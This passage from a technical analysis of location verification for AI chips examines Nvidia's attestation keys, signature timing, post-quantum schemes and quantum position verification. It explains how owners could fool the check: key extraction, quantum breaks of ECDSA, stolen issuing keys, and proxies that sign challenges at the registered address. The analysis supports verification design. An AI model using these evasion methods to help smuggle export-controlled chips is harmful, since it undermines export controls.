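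According to their reconstruction, Nvidia burns a permanent device identity key into fuses on each chip during manufacture. Only SEC2, a small security processor on the chip, can read it. The chip signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives from the identities built into its silicon. The running example uses "device key" for both keys, since a copy of the attestation key is enough to sign a report.

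It is less clear which processor does the signing. According to Nvidia's patents it is SEC2, but according to a 2023 Nvidia talk it is another processor, the FSP. Gu and colleagues think the job may have moved between designs and point out that the choice does not affect security, because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. It could affect timing, because the two may sign at different speeds.

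For its switch systems, Nvidia lists ECDSA P-384, a widely used elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and says that only the signing component can access its private key. A separate document for network devices, Nvidia (2025), lists the same curve. Nvidia's GPUs appear to use it too.

A challenge passes through several layers of software to reach the key. *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a question on Nvidia's developer forum, describes one user's understanding of the route on Hopper. The verifier's random number goes to NVML, Nvidia's management library, which passes it to the driver. The driver requests signed measurements of the running software from the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU. The report then returns through the same layers. The host fetches the chip's certificate separately, so a landmark could request it before starting the clock.

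Nvidia does not appear to have published how long a GPU takes to produce a report. Its devices use a communication standard, SPDM, that allows for delayed replies. Nvidia's command list includes RESPOND_IF_READY, which the host uses to ask again for an answer the device had not finished. A device can also declare the longest time it may need for a cryptographic reply, but this upper limit doesn't show how much the time varies.

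A verifier can measure the variation on its own chip. It would request several thousand reports from a GPU in the same room as the landmark, under light and heavy load, and record the fastest time and the time within which 99.9% of reports arrive. The difference between these two times is the slack the GPU adds.

This measurement matters because the current attestation path seems to support only one of these arrangements, signing while the clock runs. The host chooses the random number, and the GPU signs it regardless of its source. If a landmark timed a quick exchange and then requested a signature over the record, the owner could run the exchange on a machine in the permitted city and send the record to chip X to sign. Signing afterwards would be safe only if Nvidia changed the firmware so that the GPU itself computed the timed replies.

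Session keys would also need new firmware, although the H100 already has most of the necessary components. Gu and colleagues found that the GSP has hardware for AES encryption and agrees on session keys with the driver whenever confidential computing starts. But the driver runs on the host's CPU, so these keys protect traffic between the host and the GPU. For a location check, the GSP would have to agree on a key with the landmark and keep it secret from the driver.

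A valid report alone does not show where a chip is. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier determines from a report, such as whether the certificate matches the chip's firmware and whether the driver's reference values are validly signed. It also shows that the verifier accepts reports from Hopper chips. If Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service offers only monitoring for Hopper, as TecnoAndroid reported, that limit comes from the service rather than the chip.

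### Quantum-resistant signatures and the time limit

A large quantum computer could compute a P-384 private key from the public key, so manufacturers are preparing to replace such signatures. The main replacement is ML-DSA, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204. ML-DSA complicates a timing check because the amount of work needed to sign varies.

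To sign, the chip draws a random mask, uses it to build a candidate signature, and tests whether that candidate would leak information about the private key. If it would, the chip discards the candidate and starts again with a new mask. FIPS 204 gives the average number of attempts as 4.25, 5.1 or 3.85, depending on the security level.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average number of attempts is 1/p, and the chance of needing more than k attempts is (1 − p)^k. The verifier can use this to calculate how much time to allow so that honest chips fail no more than one round in a thousand, the rate that Rajaraman and colleagues used. The extra slack is the difference between that allowance and the time a signature takes when the first attempt succeeds. The time per attempt depends on the security processor, so the last two columns use illustrative values of 0.1 ms and 1 ms.

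| Version | Average attempts | Succeeds at the first attempt | 99.9% finish within | Extra relay hidden at 0.1 ms per attempt | Extra relay hidden at 1 ms per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA-44 | 4.25 | 24% | 26 attempts | 250 km | 2,500 km |
| ML-DSA-65 | 5.1 | 20% | 32 attempts | 310 km | 3,100 km |
| ML-DSA-87 | 3.85 | 26% | 23 attempts | 220 km | 2,200 km |

If each attempt took 1 ms, the check would barely work. Suppose the number of ML-DSA-65 attempts were the only thing that varied. A relay over 1,000 km of fibre adds 10 ms, which leaves time for 22 attempts, so chip X would pass about 99% of rounds. Over 3,000 km, it would have time for two attempts and would pass about 35%. FIPS 204 also allows signing without fresh randomness, but this doesn't help, because the number of attempts then depends on the message and every challenge is a new message.

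Repeating the ping removes most of the extra slack. If the verifier keeps the fastest of 20 signed replies, at least one will have needed no more than two signing attempts in all but about one in 6,000 honest checks. The verifier can therefore allow for two attempts instead of 32, which cuts the extra slack from 31 ms to 1 ms and the longest relay it could hide from 3,100 km to 100 km. The chip has to produce 20 signatures per check, which takes about 100 ms in total.

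The manufacturer could instead make the chip wait, so that every signature takes as long as 32 attempts. That removes the variation but leaves a fixed 32 ms inside the window. A forger whose server signs in under 1 ms could use the remaining 31 ms to answer from 3,100 km away.

Longer signatures also take longer to send. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for P-384. In their 5G simulation, Rajaraman and colleagues increased the reply from 103 bytes to 4.7 kB, about the size of a reply with an ML-DSA-87 signature attached. With the larger reply, the verifier's server had to be within 1,510 km of the chip to catch an attacker 3,500 km away, compared with 1,730 km for the smaller one.

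The chip can avoid all of these problems by signing after the clock has stopped. The landmark times the quick reply, stores the record and waits for the signature. The round-trip time is already fixed by then, so the time limit stays the same whether ML-DSA needs one attempt or fifty. A session key has the same effect. The chip signs once at the start and then needs about 10 µs of computing for each timed reply.

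The 5G design gives up part of this advantage because it also applies its time limit to the signed key exchange. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated the exchange without signatures, so their results do not show the problem. If the exchange without a signature takes 3.92 ms, the median for an ordinary round, and each ML-DSA signing attempt adds 1 ms, the exchange would meet the 5.72 ms limit only when the first attempt succeeded. With ML-DSA-65, about four exchanges in five would therefore fail. The verifier could leave the exchange untimed, because the timed replies already establish the distance as long as the session key stays inside the chip.

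Hash-based signatures avoid the retries. SLH-DSA, which NIST standardised alongside ML-DSA, builds each signature from a nearly fixed number of calls to a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short code. Its parameters imply about 2.2 million calls for the smallest signatures at the lowest security level, and about 105,000 for the version designed for speed. At 1 µs per call, signing would take about 2.2 seconds for the former and 0.1 seconds for the latter. A signal in fibre can reach the far side of the Earth and return in 0.2 seconds, so a time limit that allowed 2.2 seconds for signing would not narrow down where a forger was.

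LMS, an older hash-based scheme, is much faster if the chip keeps a precomputed table in memory. With common settings it needs roughly 500 to 600 hash calls, which take about half a millisecond at the same speed. Signing time varies with the message, but only enough to hide a relay of about 20 km, so the chip could sign with LMS inside the timed window. If the chip signs after the window, even a version of SLH-DSA that takes several seconds is usable, since one signature can cover all 20 pings in a check.

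## Working out which keys an attacker could hold

All three ways of signing a timed reply fail if an attacker has a copy of chip X's device key, because a machine near the landmark can then sign as chip X and reply on time. The verifier may still be able to rely on other secrets, such as a symmetric key inside the chip or the landmark's own signing key. Which of these are still safe depends on how the attacker got the device key.

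An owner can recover the private key from a chip they possess (key extraction). Someone with a large quantum computer could calculate it from the public key in the chip's certificate (a public-key break). Someone could also obtain the issuing key, which the manufacturer uses to sign certificates, and certify a false key as chip X's.

### The keys behind one signature

Gu and colleagues traced five certificates behind an H100's attestation report. They belong to Nvidia's root authority, the chip model, the provisioner, the individual chip's identity key and its attestation key. The provisioner's key is the issuing key that matters here because it signs the chip's identity certificate.

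The chip has two keys of its own, and the identity key is more useful to an attacker than the attestation key. The H100 derives its attestation key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of specific firmware, so changing that firmware should produce a new attestation key and make a stolen one useless. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, so anyone who has it can certify an attestation key of their own making, even after a firmware update. The table assumes the attacker has the identity key.

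| | Extraction from one chip | Public-key break | Theft of the issuing key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips affected | One, unless chips share a secret | Every chip whose certificate the attacker has | Every chip that the issuer could have certified |
| Chip must be in hand | Yes | No | No |
| Chip X's real device key | Lost | Lost | Safe, but the attacker can certify a false one |
| Symmetric secrets in the chip | May be lost | Safe, unless forged firmware can read them | Safe |
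| Session keys | Old sessions safe, but the attacker can open new ones | Lost, if the key exchange used elliptic curves | Old sessions safe, but the attacker can open new ones |
| Landmark's signing key | Safe | Lost, unless it is quantum-resistant | Safe |
| Firmware signatures | Safe | Lost, unless they are quantum-resistant | Safe, if Nvidia signs firmware with a separate key |

Extraction can expose the symmetric secrets in chip X, but not the landmark's signing key, which was never in the chip. An attacker who breaks the public-key scheme can compute the private keys of both the landmark and chip X from their public keys. This does not reveal the other secrets in chip X's fuses, and no known quantum algorithm does comparable damage to symmetric keys. The verifier can use those fuse secrets only if the manufacturer recorded a copy of them, or a way to test for them, before selling the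 chip.

That reasoning could fail if an attacker can forge firmware. On the H100, a security processor checks Nvidia's digital signature before starting new firmware. The chip needs only Nvidia's public key for this check, so an owner who extracts everything in the chip still cannot sign firmware for it. After a public-key break, an attacker could forge the signature. If the forged firmware ran on a processor that can read the chip's symmetric secrets, the attacker would get those secrets too, but only from chips they can load the firmware onto.

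The landmark's key matters most when the chip has to trust the landmark, for example when the chip does the timing or will run only with the landmark's signed permission. The verifier controls its own server and can move it to a quantum-resistant signature fairly easily. But chip X must also be able to check the new signature, and a chip already in use would need a firmware update to do so. Nvidia would have to deliver that update before an attacker could forge Nvidia's signature.

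A quantum computer could also decrypt recorded sessions by breaking the key exchange, which would take another run for each session. The device key alone is not enough to decrypt these sessions, but an attacker who only wants to pass the location check does not need to decrypt them.

### What Nvidia says about physical attacks

The owner of a diverted chip can keep it in a laboratory for months. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) cite an August 2025 white paper in which Nvidia states that confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced attacks by adversaries with physical access. They conclude that an attacker could potentially extract the keys. They cite published laboratory research on extracting secrets from other chips, but do not report that anyone has recovered a key from an Nvidia GPU.

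Nvidia's account of confidential computing on the H100 lists protections that the company added over several generations, including countermeasures against deliberately induced faults and a root of trust on the chip. It also describes AES authentication of firmware, which Nvidia introduced with its Volta generation. AES is symmetric, so a chip that uses it to check firmware has to contain the secret key. If many chips shared that key, an attacker who extracted it from one would weaken the security of all of them. Nvidia's public documents do not appear to settle whether any chips share a key.

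Gu and colleagues also did not study sophisticated physical attacks, which they note are difficult and likely to ruin the chip because modern GPU packages are dense and layered. Their main complaint is that most of the system is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it meets its security requirements or would withstand various attacks. They found no flaw in how the H100 stores its keys, but their work gives the verifier no independent evidence that the storage is strong.

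How much this matters depends on who is diverting the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat. They call protection of the private key the main security issue for location checks by the chip, which they expect to need better chip security than exists now. A reseller who can only store and ship chips is a much weaker opponent, but the reseller's customer may have a laboratory, so the verifier should still ask who ends up with the chips.

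### How large a quantum computer would have to be

An elliptic-curve public key is a point that the chip computes by adding a fixed starting point to itself k times, where k is the private key. Ordinary computers have no practical way to work out k from the public key, but a large enough quantum computer could do it using Shor's algorithm, from 1994.

Three quantities describe the size of a quantum attack: physical qubits, logical qubits and Toffoli gates. Physical qubits are the hardware units of a quantum computer, and they make frequent errors. Error correction combines many of them into one reliable logical qubit. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are basic three-qubit operations that take a lot of computing resources under error correction.

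Most recent estimates are for the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues estimated the resources needed for two designs in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. On superconducting hardware, either would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and finish in 18 to 23 minutes. The best earlier estimate they cite was about 9 million physical qubits, on photonic hardware.

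The team, led by Google, withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a cryptographic proof that it had them. About three months later, in June, Schrottenloher (2026) published an open design of nearly the same size in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, along with a version that works for curves over any prime field.

Other designs use fewer logical qubits and take longer. The design in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needs only 835. The one in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2026) needs 1,193 and repeats a very long computation 22 times. For the opposite tradeoff, *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a set of designs with under 30 million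 gates. Babbush and colleagues allow 15 µs per gate, and applying that speed to every design gives a rough comparison of running times.

| Design, for a 256-bit curve | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Time for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designs cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* | 1,380–2,022 | 25–28 million | 6–7 minutes |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,450 | 70 million | 18 minutes |
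| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,200 | 90 million | 23 minutes |
| Schrottenloher, any prime, fewest qubits | About 1,210 | 106 million | 26 minutes |
| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 2 billion | 8 hours |
| Chevignard and colleagues | 1,193 | 540 billion, 22 times | Nearly 6 years |

Nvidia's chips appear to use P-384, whose keys are 50% longer, so these figures are too low for chip X. They can be scaled up using Schrottenloher's any-prime design, which needs 28 point additions for a 256-bit key and, by the same rule, 44 for a 384-bit key. The number of gates in each addition grows with the square of the key length, so it rises by a factor of 2.25. Breaking one key would then take roughly 290 to 370 million gates on about 1,800 to 2,200 logical qubits, or 70 to 90 minutes at 15 µs per gate. Luo and colleagues' formula for an n-bit curve, 3n + 6⌊log₂ n⌋ + 19, gives 1,219 logical qubits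 for P-384. The longer key therefore gives the verifier little extra protection, because breaking it would take a machine perhaps 1.5 times as large as one that can break the Bitcoin curve, and about an hour longer.

Today's quantum computers are far smaller than either estimate. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts them at hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, and even the 256-bit estimate is more than a hundred times that. An attacker would also have to keep all those qubits under error correction for the whole run.

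The estimated requirements for such an attack keep falling, though. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open contest to improve the point-addition step. By September the contest had produced a version that uses about 1.7 million gates and 1,162 qubits. The Google-led team's version from March used about 2.7 million gates and 1,175 qubits, although the two counts follow slightly different conventions. Different hardware might reduce the requirements further. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 30,000 "cat qubits", a type that suppresses one of the two main kinds of error, could break a 256-bit key in an hour. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which develops such qubits, and their estimate assumes error suppression far beyond anything measured so far.

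### When elliptic-curve signatures are due to retire

In a November 2024 draft report, IR 8547, NIST proposed disallowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035, including those on P-384. It would deprecate curves weaker than the 256-bit ones after 2030, meaning agencies could still use them but would have to accept the risk.

With a deadline of this kind, buyers and manufacturers know what to stop using, but the keys Nvidia has already burned into chips' fuses cannot be changed. An H100 sold in 2024 will have the same identity key in 2035 if anyone still runs it, and a verifier that still accepts that key will be relying on a signature that NIST no longer approves. The date is meant for planning and is not a forecast of when a large enough quantum computer will exist.

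### When the issuing key is lost

The issuing key does not reveal chip X's device key, but a thief can generate a new key pair and use the issuing key to sign a certificate that presents the new public key as chip X's. This works if the verifier looks chip X up by serial number and accepts any certificate that leads back to Nvidia. It fails if the registry recorded chip X's public key at the time of sale, because the false certificate contains a different key.

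Recording the public key takes the verifier almost no effort and makes a stolen issuing key much less useful. It does not protect against extraction or a public-key break, because both give the attacker the private key that matches the public key in the registry.

The number of chips endangered by one stolen issuing key depends on how the manufacturer divides up its keys. For its switch systems, Nvidia describes a root key, an intermediate key held at its headquarters, and a separate provisioning key for each manufacturing facility. If Nvidia organises GPU certificates the same way, a key stolen from one factory would cover that factory's output, and Nvidia could revoke it. Revoking the key would also invalidate the certificates it had signed for legitimate chips, so their owners would need new certificates. If an attacker computes the issuing key instead of stealing it, the public-key break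 has already happened, and the table's column for that break applies to everything.

### The cost of one key against the value of one chip

Babbush and colleagues give the running time for recovering a key but not the price, and Tee and Happel do not say what an extraction costs. The comparison with a chip's value therefore has to be based on the resources each route uses up.

Extraction uses up chips. A smuggler needs the key and also a chip that still works, since the point of the diversion is to run it somewhere else. Let C be the laboratory cost of one attempt, V the value of the chip, and s the chance that an attempt yields the key and leaves the chip working. If every failure destroys the chip, the average cost of one usable key is:

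(C + (1 − s)V) / s

If half the attempts succeed, this is 2C + V, because each success takes, on average, two rounds of laboratory work and ruins one chip. If nine in ten succeed, the average loss from ruined chips falls to about a ninth of V per success. Extraction is worthwhile only if it costs less than the smuggler gains by keeping the chip hidden from the verifier. Every chip has its own key, so the smuggler has to pay for a new extraction each time, although C should fall with practice.

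Breaking a public key takes time on a very expensive quantum computer. At 70 to 90 minutes per key, one such computer could recover about 5,800 to 7,500 P-384 keys a year, so recovering the keys of 10,000 diverted chips in a data centre would take it well over a year. Processing many keys together would be faster. Babbush and colleagues describe a method that reuses part of the computation to derive nine keys in one run.

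All of this assumes the registry has recorded each chip's public key. If it has not, the attacker needs only one run, on the issuing key, to certify false keys for any number of chips.

The first such machines could also be used to steal bitcoin. Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, behind public keys that have been exposed for years. To anyone who wants money, an hour spent on a single AI chip looks like a poor use of the machine. A government that wants the chips for their computing power might still find it worthwhile, and may be the only kind of smuggler with access to such a machine.

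## What a nearby proxy with the chip's key can answer

Suppose the owner of chip X now has its device key and has left a small server at the registered address, 3,000 km from the chip. If the server relayed the challenge to the chip, the reply would miss the 5 ms time limit. Acting as a proxy, the server instead signs the challenge itself and replies in about 3 ms, as chip X did when it was there, so the landmark records a pass for a chip that never received the challenge.

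Tee and Happel call such a machine a decoy, and they want the check to identify the responding GPU so that a decoy cannot answer in its place. A better signature scheme, a tighter limit and more landmarks all fail to catch the proxy for the same reason.

### Why the landmark cannot tell them apart

The landmark decides whether a chip passes using only the messages it receives and their arrival times. If a proxy at chip X's registered address has the same key, does the same calculations and takes the same time over them, its messages and arrival times follow the same statistical distribution as chip X's would there. Whatever rule the landmark uses, it therefore accepts the proxy with the same probability as it would accept chip X at that address. For example, if the verifier sets a time limit that an honest chip misses once in a thousand rounds, the proxy also misses it about once in a thousand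 rounds.

To answer in the chip's place, the proxy must have everything the replies depend on and compute them at least as fast as the chip. Signing takes little computation, so an ordinary server is fast enough, and one that is too fast can delay its replies. The proxy has what it needs whenever the device key is the only secret needed to produce the reply. An attestation report also lists the firmware the chip is running, but anyone with the key can sign a false list.

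The result is the same for all three ways of attaching a signature, although they differ in which secrets the proxy uses. The table covers the case where chip X's secret bits and session keys stay on the chip, so the relay cannot use them.

| How the signature is attached | Relay to chip X, 3,000 km away | Proxy with the device key |
|---|---|---|
| Sign while the clock runs | Chip X's signature arrives after at least 20 ms: fail | Signs the challenge on the spot: pass |
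| Answer first, sign afterwards | Has to guess 128 secret bits to answer in time: fail | Chooses the secret bits, answers, then signs the record: pass |
| Session key | Has to wait for chip X to encrypt each reply: fail | Signs a new key exchange and uses the resulting session key: pass |

A tighter time limit helps catch a relay but not a proxy at the registered address, which adds no distance and so needs no extra time. The proxy may even answer faster than the real chip. If the chip takes 0.5 ms to sign and the proxy's server takes 0.1 ms, a verifier who keeps lowering the limit will start to fail the real chip before the proxy.

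Adding landmarks narrows down the position of whatever answers. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, checked where rented GPUs were by timing signals from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle from 30 probes had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not rule out Reykjavik. They used 168 probes for a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and placed it within 44 km of the claimed data centre. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms.

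Those probes timed replies from an open network port on the host computer, so they located that computer. The timings would have been the same if the GPU had been on another continent. With a signed reply, the landmarks would locate a machine that can use the key. The registered address lies inside every landmark's circle, so a proxy at that address does too.

Copies of the key also make the overlap of the circles weaker evidence of the chip's location. Chip X is a single object, so if it answers three landmarks in time, it must be where their circles overlap. But three proxies with the same key could each answer a different landmark, and there might be no machine in the overlap.

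### What a pass still proves

If a response arrives within the 5 ms limit, the verifier can still conclude that a machine within 750 km of the landmark received the challenge and answered it with chip X's device key, or with a temporary secret that someone with the device key authorised. The 750 km bound holds even if the key is compromised, unless the limit includes a long allowance for signing.

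The verifier can no longer conclude from a pass that chip X is inside the circle, that it is switched on, or that the same machine answered today and yesterday. The pass is not evidence against the owner either, since an honest chip would produce the same result.

How much a pass is worth across many chips depends on how many keys the smugglers hold. Let d be the share of registered chips that owners have diverted, and h the share of those diverted chips for which the owner has a proxy with the right key. If every honest chip passes and every diverted chip without a proxy fails, the share of passing chips that are really elsewhere is:

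dh / (1 − d + dh)

For illustration, take 10,000 registered chips, of which owners have diverted 200:

| Diverted chips with a proxy | Diverted chips that fail | Diverted chips that pass | Share of passing chips that are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 180 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| All | 0 | 200 | 2% |

In the first row, a pass rules out diversion. In the last, 2% of the passing chips are elsewhere, the same share as among all registered chips, so a pass gives no evidence about whether a chip has been diverted. Key extraction will probably leave the verifier in the middle rows, because owners have to attack their chips one at a time. A public-key break could move the verifier towards the last row, but only for smugglers who can use the quantum computer.

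### The claim that proxies cannot defeat the check

One sentence in the implementation outline that builds on the IAPS report seems to contradict all this: "VPNs, proxies, and artificial delay manipulation cannot defeat the verification system." The outline's reason is that these techniques usually add delay, which makes the chip look farther away or leaves its position less certain.

That reason applies only to machines that pass messages on. In ordinary networking, a proxy forwards traffic between two other machines and a VPN sends traffic through an intermediate server, so either would make the owner's machine a relay. The claim is nearly right for relays, although the delay added by a short relay can still fit within the slack. A machine that signs with its own copy of the key forwards nothing, so it adds no delay.

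The outline's other defences do not stop this proxy. It suggests comparing the timings with network routes, address databases and information from internet providers, but these would correctly place the responding machine in the permitted city. To make tampering less useful, it relies on timestamps from the landmarks, which protect the measurement of time, and on encrypted channels, which keep out third parties. However, the proxy is itself one end of the channel. The outline's method for combining readings tolerates some dishonest landmarks, but here every landmark is honest.

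For sites near a border, the outline proposes adding signals from Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, which a receiver can check are genuine. A proxy in the permitted city would receive genuine signals and could report its own true position, signed as chip X.

The outline's claim about proxies depends on its stated requirement that the host computer be unable to copy the GPU's credentials. The outline also describes well-resourced states as possible attackers, and they are the most likely to obtain the key.

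### The three frauds of distance bounding

Research on distance-bounding protocols sorts attacks by who is cheating and where the device is. The standard definitions all concern a device that is too far away:

- **Distance fraud:** the distant device cheats alone, for example by sending its replies before the challenges arrive.
- **Mafia fraud:** an attacker stands between the landmark and a distant device that follows the protocol honestly, and tries to make the device seem near.
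- **Terrorist fraud:** the distant device helps a nearby accomplice to pass, but gives it nothing that would let it pass alone later.

Relaying challenges to chip X is mafia fraud, because the owner is dishonest but the chip works correctly and signs what it receives. If software on the host computer gave a nearby machine one session key but not the device key, that would be close to terrorist fraud.

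A proxy with the device key falls outside all three. The definition of terrorist fraud deliberately excludes it, because an accomplice with a full copy of the key can do everything the device can. No protocol that relies on the key could resist such an accomplice, so a definition that included one would class every protocol as insecure and be useless for comparing them. Researchers who treat impersonation as a separate attack usually assume that the impersonator does not have the key.

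The exclusion also reflects the situations these protocols were designed for. An employee might help a friend through a door once but would not want the friend to have a permanent copy of the badge. Some protocols rely on this reluctance. The device prepares two lists of secret bits, a and a ⊕ k, where k is its long-term key, and each challenge bit determines which list it answers from. An accomplice needs both lists to reply in time, but anyone with both can compute the key, since a ⊕ (a ⊕ k) = k.

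The owner of a diverted chip has no such reluctance, because the accomplice is the owner's own server and the owner loses nothing by giving it a permanent copy of the key. A protocol that is secure against terrorist fraud can still help keep session secrets inside a chip whose key is safe, but its security proof does not cover a proxy that already has the key.

### Using position as the only credential

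A location check that needed no keys would not be vulnerable to key leaks. In position-based cryptography, a party's location serves as its credential. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a bank teller, whom customers trust because she is behind the bank's bullet-proof window, not because she shows them identification. The paper proves that no protocol can securely verify a position in the standard model, where attackers can copy messages and work together.

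Suppose two landmarks are 600 km apart on a straight line, and a device claims to be at the midpoint. The landmarks each send half of a challenge at the same time, and the halves, travelling at the vacuum speed of light, meet at the midpoint after 1 ms. The device combines them by a public rule and sends the answer to both landmarks, where it arrives 2 ms after the halves were sent.

The attackers put one machine 100 km from each landmark and leave the midpoint empty. The left-hand machine copies the left half of the challenge as it passes. The right half reaches this machine after travelling 500 km, which takes 1.67 ms. The machine then computes the answer and sends it 100 km back to the left landmark, where it arrives at 2 ms. The right-hand machine does the same on its side, and both landmarks receive the correct answer exactly on time.

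The 100 km figure makes no difference. If the landmarks are D km apart and the machine is a km from its own landmark, the other half of the challenge travels D − a km to the machine and the answer travels a km back to the landmark. The total is always D km, the same as for an honest device at the midpoint. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) points out that the impossibility holds even if some mathematical problems are too hard for the attackers to solve, because the attackers only copy messages and apply a public rule.

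A secret inside the device blocks this attack, because the machines on either side can copy the challenge but cannot compute the answer. The 2009 proof therefore does not rule out a location check whose keys are safe. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game (2012)* notes that earlier positioning schemes can be proven secure against a single attacker but can be broken by several who cooperate. Once the owner of chip X can copy its key, several proxies could use the copies to make the chip appear to be at a place where there is no machine.

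An owner evading export controls would rarely need such an elaborate attack. The attackers in the proof surround a place they cannot enter, as *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier for Quantum Position Verification* (2026) makes explicit, but the owner of chip X controls the registered address and can put a single proxy there.

Chandran and colleagues found a way to verify positions if attackers can retain only a limited part of the information that the landmarks send. Even if that limit is realistic, their method would not stop a proxy at the registered address, because the proxy receives the signals just as an honest device would.

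### Kent's tag with a secret inside

In earlier proposals for "quantum tagging", an adversary could look inside the tag but could not alter it. *Quantum Tagging for Tags Containing Secret Classical Data* (Kent, 2010) instead gives the tag a secret random string of bits, shared only with the landmarks. The landmarks can then authenticate the tag's position securely against an adversary with unlimited computing power.

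On a line, the tag divides its string into blocks of four bits. The left landmark sends one random bit, a, and the right landmark sends another, b, so that they arrive together. The tag returns bit number 2a + b of the current block to both landmarks, counting from zero, and never releases the other three. For example, if a is 1 and b is 0, it returns bit 2. A machine that does not know the string can only guess the bit, and is right half the time. It could query a tag somewhere else before both inputs have arrived, but then it would have to guess an input, and a wrong guess uses up the block.

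Kent uses quantum key distribution, which creates new shared secrets from quantum signals, to replace the used bits so that the check can continue indefinitely. Without quantum key distribution, the tag works until its secret string runs out. In his version for three dimensions, each landmark requests one of two bits per query. A relay that queries the distant tag early has a three in four chance of answering each query correctly, so its chance of passing 48 queries is about one in a million. Those queries use 96 bits, so a megabyte of secret string would last for about 83,000 checks with one landmark, or more than nine years of hourly checks.

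A public-key break would not expose the string or the chip's other symmetric secrets, but extraction would. Kent assumes that the adversary cannot read the string "by any means", but an owner with a laboratory might be able to. The owner could then copy the string to a proxy, which would give the right bit every time.

### What quantum position verification adds

The attack on two landmarks works because anyone can copy an ordinary message. Quantum position verification relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, such as the polarisation of a single photon.

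Fan-Yuan, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested one version in *Relativistic Position Verification with Coherent States*. One landmark sends a faint pulse of light whose polarisation encodes a bit in one of two ways. Each landmark also sends 20 ordinary bits. The device looks up all 40 in a table to find which way to measure the pulse, then sends the result to both landmarks. A machine on one side of the device cannot choose the right measurement until the bits from the far side arrive. It also cannot keep the pulse and send a copy to a second machine on the other side, so the two machines make errors that an honest device would not.

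Attackers can get around this if they share enough entanglement, meaning particles prepared together so that measurements on them are linked. *Breaking the Bounded Entanglement Barrier* notes that enough entanglement can defeat any such protocol, so every design has to assume some limit on what attackers have or can do. Two other groups reported experiments in 2026. In *Quantum Position Verification with Remote Untrusted Devices*, Kavuri, Zhang and colleagues used a Bell test, which confirms entanglement from the measurement results alone, so the landmarks do not have to trust the quantum equipment. In *Loss-Tolerant Quantum Position Verification for Metropolitan Area Networks*, Kon, Bigagli and colleagues had the device create pairs of entangled photons and send one of each pair to a landmark, so photons lost on the way do not weaken the security.

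| | Kavuri and colleagues | Fan-Yuan and colleagues | Kon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the test | Landmarks 195 m apart | Landmarks about 2 km apart | Device about 60 m away |
| Time for one check | 2 or 4 minutes | About 5 seconds | Just under 22 minutes of data |
| Precision | 2.5 times narrower, on a line, than the best non-quantum method | Within 75 m | Within 58 m of one landmark and 65 m of the other |
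| Highest chance that an absent attacker passes | 1 in 2^64 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 100 |
| Assumed limit on the attacker | Almost no entanglement shared in advance | Fewer than 10 million entangled pairs per second | Same strategy in every round, with limited access to the public rule |

Kon and colleagues estimate that their design could reach more than 100 km with better optical fibre, compared with about 6 km for Kavuri and colleagues' set-up and 11 km for Fan-Yuan and colleagues'. *Classical Verifier Position Verification from Non-Local Games* (Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty, 2026) describes another design, so far only theoretical, that needs no quantum link to the landmarks. The landmarks would exchange only ordinary messages with several quantum devices at one site, such as a data centre.

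If these systems worked at the scale of a city, they could restore part of what the verifier loses when keys leak. The verifier would know that some machine was where the landmarks' circles overlap, and that several machines around it had not produced the replies together.

The verifiers would still not know that the machine that answered was chip X. Kon, Bigagli and colleagues define a successful attacker as one "without a presence at the claimed location", which excludes a proxy at the site. The rule for choosing the measurement is public, so anyone at the site with suitable equipment can follow it. Kavuri and colleagues conclude from a passed test that someone carried out a quantum operation in the target region, and Kon, Kaleoglu and Chakraborty conclude that the required quantum devices are in the region.

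Those devices are photon sources, detectors and fast optical switches, none of which an AI chip contains. The owner could leave the optical equipment at the registered address and ship the GPU abroad. The check could locate chip X only if the chip took part in the exchange using a secret of its own. If that secret is the device key, a proxy with the key can take part instead. Kavuri and colleagues list leaked keys, cloned hardware and broken cryptographic assumptions among the ways to spoof ordinary ranging, and a quantum check that relied on the device key for identity would have the same weakness.

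### What the proxy cannot do

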